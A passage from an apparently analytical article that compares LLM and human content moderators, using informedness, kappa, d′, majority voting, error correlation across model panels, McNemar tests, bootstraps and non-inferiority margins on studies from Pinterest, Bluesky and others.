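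The Claude models answered the same question as the raters but flagged about three times as many comments as the crowd did. The researchers therefore ran a second test. Each Claude model rated a sample of comments from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged the highest-rated ones until the number matched the crowd's. For the open-weight models, they used the probability that the model gave to a toxic answer. In the table, informedness and d′ follow from the published rates:

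| Labeler | Share flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Informedness | Kappa | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 53.0 | 0.43 | 1.75 |
| Sonnet 5.5, own verdicts | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 51.3 | 0.23 | 1.39 |
| Haiku 5.5, own verdicts | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 46.3 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| Sonnet 5.5, matched share | 7.5% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 33.2 | 0.33 | 1.34 |
| Haiku 5.5, matched share | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 31.4 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
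| Llama 3.1 8B, matched share | 7.5% | 35.6% | 5.3% | 30.3 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Detoxify, matched share | 7.6% | 54.2% | 3.8% | 50.4 | 0.50 | 1.88 |

Sonnet's own verdicts look nearly as good as one human rater's by informedness, but about half as good by kappa. Out of 1,000 comments, Sonnet correctly flags about 56 and wrongly flags about 215, while the rater correctly flags about 40 and wrongly flags about 60. The wrong flags barely affect informedness, as with Finley's false alarms.

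Matching the share flagged lowers Sonnet's informedness by 18 points but raises its kappa. Its d′ barely changes, which suggests that the second test changed how strict Sonnet was, not how well it recognizes toxic comments. The rater has a higher d′ than Sonnet in either test. The rater also flags slightly more than the matched models, but that doesn't explain the gap in recall. If Sonnet flagged 10% of comments with the same d′, its recall would be about 45%, still below the rater's 60%.

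The rater has an advantage here, however, because the crowd defines what counts as toxic and the rater is part of the crowd. Detoxify, a small classifier from 2020, has a similar advantage because its developers trained it on comment data from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective toxicity scorer. It matches the crowd better than any of the LLMs when they flag the same share of items. These results don't show whether a human or a model would be better at applying a policy written by specialists, which is what Pinterest tests.

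The LLMs were also more likely to wrongly flag comments that used the word "you" often, a pattern that was much weaker in the single rater's errors. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form, and 51% of those with four or more. The single rater flagged 6% and 10%. When the researchers replaced "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies further down a thread, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. On a live platform, users who address each other directly would have their comments wrongly flagged more often, even if the overall false-positive rate looked acceptable.

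### Comparing models with a whole moderation system

Majumdar and colleagues compared LLMs with Bluesky's moderation as a whole rather than with individual reviewers. Bluesky uses automatic detection for sexual and graphic content and human moderators for rudeness, intolerance and threats. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, GPT-5.6 had 0.41 and Bluesky had 0.22. Bluesky's precision was 100%, so its low score came entirely from violations it didn't label.

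The researchers showed every post to the models, whereas Bluesky's moderators had presumably never seen most of them. The moderators may therefore have missed violations because they never saw the posts, not because they judged them badly. The result is good evidence that an LLM reading every post would catch violations that Bluesky now misses, but it provides little evidence about whether the LLM would judge a given post better than a moderator who read it.

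The choice of posts matters at least as much. This is how Gemini 3.5 did on three groups of 1,000 posts, with the last two columns again worked out from the published figures:

| Posts | Violating share | F1 | False-positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.60 | about 1.5% | about 65 |
| Similar to posts Bluesky had labeled | 34.6% | 0.83 | about 12% | about 75 |
| Labeled as harmful by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.92 | about 68% | about 29 |

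Gemini's F1 is highest on the posts where its informedness is lowest. Its F1 there is 0.92, only slightly above the 0.91 that flagging every post would give. The group includes 163 posts that Bluesky labeled as harmful and the researchers judged acceptable, and Gemini flagged about two-thirds of them. Those flags count as errors because the researchers' judgments are the reference, but they would all be correct if Bluesky's labels were used instead.

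Better tools can also raise the human baseline. In a pilot at Google, Thomas and colleagues had an LLM highlight the words in a post that might break a policy. The same raters worked for two weeks without the highlights and then two weeks with them, judging at least 500 items in each period. Their recall rose by 9 points and their precision by 11, though some of the gain could have come from easier items in the second period. If highlighting helped Pinterest's reviewers half as much, Gemini's 4.5-point lead in area B would probably disappear, and reviewers assisted by an LLM would be a third option alongside people or an LLM working alone.

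Platforms leave most of these details out of their public statements. The Meta statement that Dupré quotes reports 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, but it doesn't identify the human reviewers, the policies or the source of the correct labels. Both figures are also averages, and an AI system could beat reviewers on average but still be worse than they are in some languages. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English, and the models in *AI vs. Human Moderators* generally did worse on non-English videos too. A platform would need to publish results for each language to settle the dispute.

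## Majority votes of three humans or three models

Pinterest labeled its prevalence samples by a majority vote of three human reviewers until it switched to an LLM, and a team can also take a majority vote of three LLMs. The vote corrects one labeler's mistake when the other two are right, so it helps only if the three tend to make mistakes on different items.

### What three independent labelers would achieve

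Suppose that each of three labelers flags a certain kind of item with probability q, independently of the others. All three flag it with probability q³. Exactly two flag it with probability 3q²(1 − q), since any of the three can be the one who passes it. The majority therefore flags it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³.

The formula applies to recall and to the false-positive rate alike. The next table applies it to Pinterest's reviewer, using the rates reconstructed earlier, and compares the result with the change that Tian and colleagues measured on the adult-content gold set:

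| | One reviewer | Three independent reviewers | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75.0% | 84.4% | +9.4 | +4.0 |
| False-positive rate | 13.1% | 4.7% | −8.4 | −2.8 |
| Informedness | 61.9 | 79.7 | +17.8 | +6.8 |

The real majority achieved less than two-fifths of the predicted gain in informedness.

The formula assumes that the three labelers are equally good, but differences in ability can't explain much of the shortfall. Three independent reviewers with recalls of 65%, 75% and 85% would reach 84.9% recall by majority vote, slightly more than three reviewers at 75% each. The formula fails because it also assumes that the labelers' errors are independent and, implicitly, that every violation is equally easy to spot.

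### Hard items and shared mistakes

Subtracting q from the formula gives the change that voting makes:

q(1 − q)(2q − 1).

Voting raises recall on violations that most reviewers catch (q above one half) and lowers it on violations that most reviewers miss (q below one half).

In the earlier split of the 580 violations, a reviewer catches 90% of the 400 blatant ones and about 42% of the 180 subtle ones. A majority of three would catch 97% of the blatant violations but only 38% of the subtle ones. Overall recall would rise from 75% to 78.7%, a gain of 3.7 points, even though the reviewers don't influence one another. Because the split is invented, the similarity to Pinterest's 4.0-point gain doesn't prove that uneven difficulty explains Pinterest's result, but the example shows that uneven difficulty alone could produce a shortfall of this size.

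In this example, adding many more reviewers would eventually lower recall. Five reviewers would reach 79.1%, but a very large crowd would catch all the blatant violations and none of the subtle ones, for a recall of 69%, which is worse than one reviewer's.

False positives work the same way. If 60 of the 420 acceptable items look suspicious enough that a single reviewer flags 60% of them, a majority of three will flag about 65% of them. A shared mistake in training, like the earlier one about drawn nudity, is the extreme case, because the vote on each drawing is unanimous and wrong.

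Studies of other platforms' content also suggest that some items are harder to judge than others. In a 200-item pilot for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which concerns hate speech on TikTok, annotators were unanimous on 63% of the comments that the majority considered acceptable but on only 30% of those it considered anti-immigrant. On a separate sample of 120 items, an expert agreed with individual crowd workers 84.6% of the time and with their majority 88.3% of the time. If the workers had disagreed with the expert independently of one another, a majority vote of just three would have matched the expert 93.6% of the time.

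*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement in a hate-speech dataset was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. This is probably because annotators draw that line in different places. A majority vote on such posts follows the middle annotator's threshold, which may differ from the policy's.

### Pinterest's panels in two more policy areas

Dobi and colleagues report majority votes for both people and LLMs, again in percentage points relative to one reviewer:

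| Area | Majority of three | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reviewers | +3.4 | +3.3 | +3.4 | −1.9 | +5.1 |
| A | LLMs | +3.7 | −5.0 | −1.8 | −2.7 | −2.3 |
| B | Reviewers | +2.6 | +2.8 | +2.7 | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| B | LLMs | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −1.0 |

The human majority reduces both kinds of error in both areas, as it did for adult content. The LLM majority is slightly worse than a single reviewer on informedness.

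Dobi and colleagues are more positive about the LLM panel. They write that, compared with using a single model, it "improves recall and lowers FPR simultaneously" because the models outvote one another's individual errors. They describe the panel only as three independent LLM calls, but its members were probably Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 (high) and Claude Opus 4.6, the three models listed for both areas. If so, the claim can be checked against each of them:

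| Area | Panel compared with | Recall | False-positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Average member | +1.0 | −2.0 | +3.0 |
| A | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −9.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| A | GPT-5.4 (high) | +3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| A | Claude Opus 4.6 | +9.0 | 0.0 | +9.0 |
| B | Average member | +0.7 | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −8.6 | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| B | GPT-5.4 (high) | +7.1 | +1.2 | +5.9 |
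| B | Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.7 | −1.5 | +5.3 |

The claim is true of the average member, but the panel improves on both rates of an individual model in only one of six comparisons, against Opus in area B. The panel has lower informedness than Gemini in both areas, so a team that wanted the highest informedness would do better to run Gemini alone and save the cost of the other two calls.

In area A, the panel has the same false-positive rate as GPT-5.4 (high) and catches 3 more of every 100 violations. In area B, a team could match the panel's false-positive rate by sending a random 28% of items to Gemini and the rest to GPT-5.4 (high), but recall would be about 2.7 points lower than the panel's. The panel could therefore be a sensible choice for measuring prevalence, where false positives do the most damage, despite its lower informedness.

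A panel's majority vote can perform worse than its best member even if the errors are independent. If three independent labelers have recalls of 90%, 70% and 70%, their majority vote has a recall of 86.8%, because the two weaker labelers sometimes outvote the strongest. Correlated errors make this worse, since the weaker labelers then agree on wrong answers more often.

### How many votes a panel is worth

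*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine LLMs from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

Kohli recorded which pairs each model got wrong and calculated the correlation φ between the errors of every two models. φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they get exactly the same pairs wrong. The average φ was 0.391.

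To turn this into a number of votes, let v be the variance of one vote. The average of n independent votes has a variance of v/n, while the average of k votes with correlation φ between each two has a variance of v[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Three models would be equivalent to about 1.7. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

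All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, so a unanimous answer is not practically certain to be right on items like these.

The panel was no more useful than its best member in any of the four main tests:

| Test | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted for independent errors |
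|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first test, removing any one of six models from the panel raised its accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy barely helped. Choosing models from different developers did not guarantee low correlation, since each of the three most correlated pairs contained models from two different developers.

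The comparison slightly favors the best single model, because Kohli identified it using the same items used to score it. A platform could avoid this bias by choosing a model on half of its gold set and scoring it on the other half. The tests also weren't about moderation, and people disagreed on many of the sentence pairs.

People's errors appear to be less correlated. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the first three tests. Pinterest's reviewers may be less independent than that, since they share a policy and a training program. If the chance of flagging an item varies across items according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, correlation multiplies the gain from a majority of three by

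(1 − φ)²/(1 + φ).

Under the assumed beta curve, the majority's measured gains on the adult-content set imply a φ of about 0.27 on violating items and 0.33 on acceptable ones. Three reviewers are therefore equivalent to roughly 1.8 to 1.9 independent votes, only slightly more than three of Kohli's models. These values are rough because the beta curve is a guess.

### Newer models and the limits of the measure

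Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a similar test in which LLMs chose the better of two chatbot responses. Their ten main judges were five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

The study also tested three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, whose errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the models averaged 92% accuracy and their majority vote reached 93.3%. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have reached about 98%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the models averaged 71% and their majority vote reached 68%, although the study counts ties as errors, which may account for part of the drop.

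The effective number of votes is a poor guide to which panel is most accurate. On RewardBench, an eleven-model panel that mixed stronger and weaker models had 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for the three strong models, but its majority was less accurate, at 91.5%. Nearly identical votes from good labelers can produce a more accurate majority than independent votes from weak ones. Hossain and colleagues also built a test in which some judges shared a weakness, and the measured correlation fell as the majority became less reliable. A team should therefore score the panel on the gold set instead of estimating its quality from φ.

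### Panels that label harmful posts

The evidence from social media is more favorable to voting. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had six LLMs from three model families label posts about the 2024 US election. They compared the labels for 1,000 posts with the majority answer of three crowd workers, using Cohen's kappa:

| Category | Average single model | Best single model | Average panel of three | Best panel of three |
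|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Conspiracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 | – |

The average panel agreed with the crowd more closely than the average model did, but it only tied with the best single model on conspiracy and trailed it on the other two categories. The best panels generally combined different model families, and panels of five did slightly worse than panels of three. The study also covers satire and sensationalism, but the published single-model scores for those two are identical, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

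*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used crowd workers rather than policy specialists for its reference labels, found that majority voting increased agreement between people and LLMs. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, rose by 0.08 when three people voted and by 0.07 when the LLMs did. Some of a panel's apparent improvement may therefore come from averaging out individual quirks, without bringing its labels any closer to a written policy.

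A team can also build a panel so that its members make different mistakes. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, did this for a competition to detect harmful tweets from a German right-wing extremist network. They trained different types of models on different selections of the data and chose nine to vote on each of the four tasks, partly based on how little their errors overlapped. Their panels came first in all four tasks.

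Compared with the team's simplest six-voter panel, the winning panel raised macro-F1 by 0.4 points for calls to action, where the voters mostly agreed, and by 4.7 points for attacks on the democratic order, where they disagreed most. Some of the gain came from stronger models. The winning panels beat other teams' systems, but that does not show that each panel beat its own best member. Selecting the panels involved 469 trained models and about 4,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

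### When a majority is worth its cost

On the adult-content set, a majority of three reviewers would avoid about 35 mistakes per 1,000 items compared with one reviewer, but would take 2,000 extra reviews, or about 57 per mistake avoided. A platform can get the same labels with fewer reviews by asking a third reviewer only when the first two disagree, since the third can't otherwise change the result. With the correlations estimated above, the first two would disagree on about 22% of the items, so this method would take about 35 extra reviews per mistake avoided. The extra reviews may be worthwhile for removing accounts or checking an LLM, but hardly for routine labels whose errors do little harm.

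Cost matters less for LLMs, since Dobi and colleagues put the cost of an LLM label at about 95% below that of human review, so three calls still cost less than one person. It matters more whether the vote beats the best single model. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had twelve LLMs vote on medical exam questions. The vote was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best model alone, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best four-model panel, chosen after the results were known, gained 1.1 points at 3.1 times the cost. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain.

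Voting makes more sense when nobody knows which model is best. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) proposes it for researchers without gold labels, and found that the majority vote of eleven models often matched or beat the best individual models. A platform with a gold set can identify its best model directly. It should pay for a panel only if the panel scores better at the operating point the platform needs, as Pinterest's panel may for measuring prevalence.

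The human majority is also a harder standard for an LLM to meet than one reviewer, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds. On adult content, GPT-5 with the balanced prompt is 3.0 points of informedness behind one reviewer but 9.8 behind the majority. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats one reviewer in both of the newer tests, but it trails the majority by 4.4 points in area A and leads it by only 0.3 in area B. The majority is the relevant comparison for Pinterest's prevalence figures because the LLM replaced a human majority there. Dobi and colleagues validate the LLM's prevalence measurements against a majority of three people before launching a new metric.

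## Telling a real difference from chance

A gap as small as the 0.3 points between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Pinterest's human majority could easily be due to chance. Every labeler would score slightly differently on another gold set of the same size and kind, and the ranking might change. A team can estimate how large a gap chance could produce, and the estimate is more precise if all the labelers judged the same items.

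### Scoring both labelers on the same items

On adult content, the majority of three reviewers had a recall 4.0 points higher than one reviewer's. Suppose that their answers on the running example's 580 violating items overlap like this:

| | Reviewer catches it | Reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority catches it** | 418 | 40 | 458 |
| **Majority misses it** | 17 | 105 | 122 |
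| **Total** | 435 | 145 | 580 |

The difference in recall comes from the 57 items on which the majority and the reviewer disagree. The majority catches 40 of these and the reviewer catches the other 17, so the majority's recall is higher by 23/580, or 4.0 percentage points.

Let b and c be the two kinds of disagreement (40 and 17) and n the number of violating items. The standard error of the difference is

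√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which comes to 1.3 points. The 95% interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 1.4 to 6.5 points. If the team had tested the majority and the reviewer on separate samples of 580 violations, the interval would be about −0.9 to 8.8, and it couldn't rule out that the majority was no better. The gain from pairing depends on the overlap. Two labelers whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other would get almost the same interval either way.

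McNemar's test applies the same idea. If the two labelers were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 23/√57 = 3.05.

Equally good labelers would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time (p = 0.002). With separate samples, p would be 0.11.

Several versions of the test exist, and the choice can matter when there are few disagreements. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 161 cancer patients whom doctors assessed before and after a further course of treatment. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and six lost one. The simple version described above gives p = 0.033, while the "exact" version that textbooks recommend for small samples gives 0.053, so only the simple version finds a significant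 difference at the usual 5% level. Fagerland and colleagues compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version was much too cautious. The simple version's false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded the intended 5%, but never 5.4%. A compromise called the mid-p version never exceeded 5% and was almost as good at detecting real differences. They recommend either the simple version or the mid-p version.

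According to *Compbdt*, a paper on a program for comparing diagnostic tests, medical researchers traditionally run McNemar's test twice, once for sensitivity and once for specificity. For moderation, that means one test on the violating items and another on the acceptable ones. A single test on the whole gold set would compare accuracy, which could show no change if a labeler caught more of the violating items but also wrongly flagged more of the acceptable ones.

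### A paired bootstrap for informedness

Informedness combines both groups of items, so McNemar's test doesn't apply to it directly. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for comparing two medical tests by informedness, including one for when both tests are used on the same patients. That formula needs a measure of how closely the two tests agree, and statisticians have used different measures. A bootstrap resamples the data instead, so it doesn't require choosing a measure.

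An evaluator can calculate a 95% interval for the difference between two labelers' informedness by resampling the gold items. Each item has a row with its gold label and both labelers' answers. In each repetition, the evaluator draws 580 rows at random from the violating items, putting each row back after drawing it, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator draws 420 rows from the non-violating items in the same way, then calculates both labelers' informedness on the drawn rows and subtracts one from the other. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The two answers to an item must stay in the same row, because drawing them separately would lose the pairing between them.

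Suppose that, of the 420 acceptable items, 21 are wrongly flagged only by the reviewer and 9 only by the majority. The majority's lead in informedness is then 6.8 points, as in Pinterest's table. The bootstrap interval would be about 3.2 to 10.4 points, compared with 0.3 to 13.3 for separate samples.

The same procedure works for F1, precision or any other score. When many items are near-copies, the team should resample all the copies together, since twenty versions of one meme aren't twenty independent tests. The bootstrap also fails if a labeler makes no mistakes of one kind. A labeler that catches all 30 violations in a small set will catch all 30 in every resample, so the bootstrap will show no uncertainty in its recall. Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, builds intervals from Wilson score limits instead, which in this case would allow a true recall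 as low as 89%.

### What chance could do to Pinterest's table

Tian and colleagues don't publish uncertainty intervals or the size of the gold set. Dobi and colleagues also omit both for the newer models, although they give 95% intervals for their prevalence estimates. Other researchers do report intervals for labelers. De-Marcos and colleagues give one for each model's accuracy, such as 96.1% to 98.0% for a Grok model that scored 97.1% on one dataset.

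A reader can still estimate how much of Pinterest's differences might be due to chance by assuming a sample size. The next table assumes 1,000 items, 58% of them violating, and uses the reconstructed error rates. One margin of error treats the two labelers' samples as separate. The other is the smallest margin that the published differences allow, and it applies only if the labelers' answers overlap as much as possible.

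| Compared with one reviewer | Informedness | Margin, separate samples | Smallest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +6.8 | ±6.5 | ±2.2 |
| GPT-5 (balanced) | −3.0 | ±7.0 | ±4.5 |
| GPT-5 (min FPR) | −9.8 | ±6.9 | ±2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (balanced) | −11.0 | ±7.2 | ±4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (balanced) | −25.3 | ±6.8 | ±5.9 |

GPT-5's deficit with the balanced prompt is within the margin of error even in the most favorable case, so 1,000 items aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5 or the reviewer had the higher informedness. That would take between 2,300 and 5,400 items, depending on the overlap. The other LLMs' deficits are too large to be due to chance on a set of 1,000 items. But on a set of 100 items, the margin for GPT-4.1 with separate samples would be about ±23 points, so its 11-point deficit could be due to chance.

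GPT-5's recall and false-positive rate both clearly differ from the reviewer's. With separate samples of the same size, its recall is 13.5 ± 4.4 points higher and its false-positive rate is 16.5 ± 5.4 points higher. It remains unclear whether the gain in recall outweighs the rise in false positives when both count equally.

The evidence for GPT-4.1's 1.3-point lead over GPT-4o in informedness is weaker. The margin of error on the difference would be ±7.7 points if the models had been tested on separate samples, and it is at least ±1.6 points in any case, which is larger than the lead. Pinterest has the individual answers and could calculate the actual margin with a paired bootstrap in a few minutes.

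### The luckiest prompt

These margins assume that nobody chose the labeler because of its score. But prompt engineers try many versions on the gold set and keep the one that scores best. That prompt is likely to be good, but chance is also likely to have raised its score.

Suppose that a team writes ten prompts, all exactly as good as the reviewer in the running example. On 1,000 items, each prompt's measured informedness has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will look about 4 points better than it is. Prompts for the same model share many of their mistakes, which makes the bias smaller:

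| Equally good prompts tried | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation of 0.5 | Bias, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Tian and colleagues give an example of a release standard: an informedness 5% above a non-expert's. If the 5% is relative, that means about 3 points above this reviewer. If you test ten independent prompts that are no better than the reviewer, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three, even if the reviewer's score is exactly right.

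The table probably understates the problem, because engineers also reword a prompt to fix its mistakes on particular items, and those changes may not help with other items. Tian and colleagues don't say how many versions Pinterest tried. If the bias were 2 points, GPT-5's real deficit with the balanced prompt would be about 5 points instead of 3.

The usual remedy is to set aside part of the gold set. Engineers might tune prompts on 600 items and score only the final choice on the other 400. This makes the score less precise, since the margin on the reviewer's informedness is about ±7.6 points with 400 items and ±4.8 with 1,000. If the final prompt scores badly and the engineers revise it and test it on the same 400 items, those items become part of the tuning set and are less useful as a test.

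Each new release of Pinterest's gold set includes unseen items. These may be harder than the old ones, but reviewers find them harder too, so comparing a prompt with a reviewer is still fair if both label the new items.

### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

If GPT-5's difference from the reviewer is −3.0 ± 7.0 points, the difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they are equally good, since GPT-5 could be 10 points worse. Smaller gold sets make it easier to find no significant difference, which gives a platform that wants to justify replacing its reviewers an incentive to use a small one.

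A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team decides beforehand how much worse a replacement may be, and accepts it only if the data rule out anything worse than that. Here are four possible results with a margin of 5 points:

| 95% interval for the difference | Shown to differ? | Shown to be no more than 5 points worse? |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to +4 | No | No |
| −4 to +2 | No | Yes |
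| −4 to −1 | Yes, worse | Yes |
| −12 to −6 | Yes, worse | No |

In the row with an interval from −4 to −1, the replacement is definitely both worse than the reviewer and good enough. Adopting it can be sensible if it is an LLM that costs a twentieth as much.

Showing this takes a lot of expert labels. Suppose that two labelers both have the running example's error rates, and a team wants an 80% chance of showing that one is no more than 5 points of informedness worse than the other, in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The team would need about 2,900 gold items if it ignored the pairing. With a margin of 2 points, it would need about 18,000. Pairing reduces both numbers, by half if the two labelers' answers have a correlation of 0.5.

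Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest use something like a margin. They launch a prevalence metric only if the LLM's differences from human labeling are within "policy-specific tolerance bounds". They don't publish the bounds or say whether the whole interval has to fall inside them or only the measured difference. On a small set, that could decide whether the metric launches.

### One named reviewer or a random one

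Any comparison with "one human" also depends on which human is chosen. A team might compare an LLM with a particular reviewer, or with whoever in the pool is assigned the item. *"You" Is Not Toxic* takes the second approach and reports the median result of 20 random draws.

Beating one reviewer is little evidence of beating the others. Results for a pool of reviewers have an extra source of uncertainty, because the reviewers who labeled the gold set are themselves a sample. Suppose five reviewers each label 200 of the 1,000 items, and true informedness varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 8 points. The margin of error on the pool's average is then about ±8.5 points, compared with ±4.8 if that variation is ignored. To narrow it, the team would need more reviewers, because more gold items would hardly help.

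*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that compares an LLM with each human annotator in turn. The test is designed for researchers who have no gold labels, so it uses the other annotators' labels as the reference. It needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items that several of them have labeled are usually enough.

The test starts by leaving out one person, say Ana. For each item, it compares the share of the others who agree with the LLM to the share who agree with Ana. Whoever has the larger share wins the item, and equal shares are a tie. Suppose the LLM wins 8 of 100 items, Ana wins 12 and the other 80 are ties. Counting ties for both, the LLM is at least as good as Ana on 88% of the items, and Ana is at least as good as the LLM on 92%.

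A paired t-test then checks whether the LLM's percentage is higher than Ana's minus an allowance, ε, for the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.15, the LLM's percentage has to be above 77%, and its 88% is significantly above that (p = 0.008). The LLM therefore "wins" against Ana, although Ana did better on more items. The test repeats this comparison for each person, correcting for multiple tests, and the LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

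The result depends heavily on ε. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with models such as GPT-4o, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

They also describe a version for cases where one expert's labels are the reference and the people are non-experts, which is close to Pinterest's situation. An item then counts only if exactly one of the LLM and the person matches the expert. These are the same disagreements that McNemar's test uses, and the gap between the two percentages is the difference in accuracy. An ε of 0.15 therefore lets the LLM be up to 15 points less accurate than the person. On a gold set of 1,000 items, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the balanced prompt would probably pass against Pinterest's reviewer because it is only 10.9 points less accurate, even though it wrongly flags about 70% of acceptable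 items.

Another variant weights both classes equally, so the gap becomes half the difference in informedness. Gemini would then have a deficit of 17.3 points and fail. But an ε of 0.15 would still allow a loss of 30 points of informedness, so a platform should set its own margin instead of using the suggested one. Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero to test whether an LLM is better than people.

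### Drawing the human from a pool

On many platforms no two items have the same set of reviewers, so there is no Ana to leave out. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for this case in 2026. It needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. With its default settings, it works like this:

1. Draw items at random with replacement, as in an ordinary bootstrap.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random.
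3. Make a copy of these panels in which the LLM's label replaces one human label, again chosen at random.
4. Calculate agreement, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, for the all-human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add an allowance of 10% of the human disagreement (one minus the human alpha).
6. Repeat 300 times. The LLM passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

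If the human alpha is 0.70, the allowance is 0.03, so the mixed panels' alpha has to stay reliably above 0.67. The allowance grows as people disagree more, which makes the test too easy when they barely agree. In simulations, even an LLM that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if the human alpha is at least 0.2.

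One study tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to 300 items from each. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. In 12 of those 71, agreement fell slightly but stayed within the allowance. In four other pairings, agreement stayed level or rose, but the LLM still failed because the result was too uncertain.

When Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompting technique on each dataset, the number of passes rose to 95, while no single technique passed more than 83 times. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because they used the same items to choose the best technique and to test it.

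The CIFAR-10H dataset has independent correct answers for its pictures, so it can be used to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

On material closer to moderation, no model passed on a hate-speech dataset, but four passed with their best prompts on chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. That test drew raters from the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues ran it separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters. A random draw from a pool mostly reflects its largest groups, so a platform with reviewers in many countries could miss the same kind of failure if it tested only on the whole pool.

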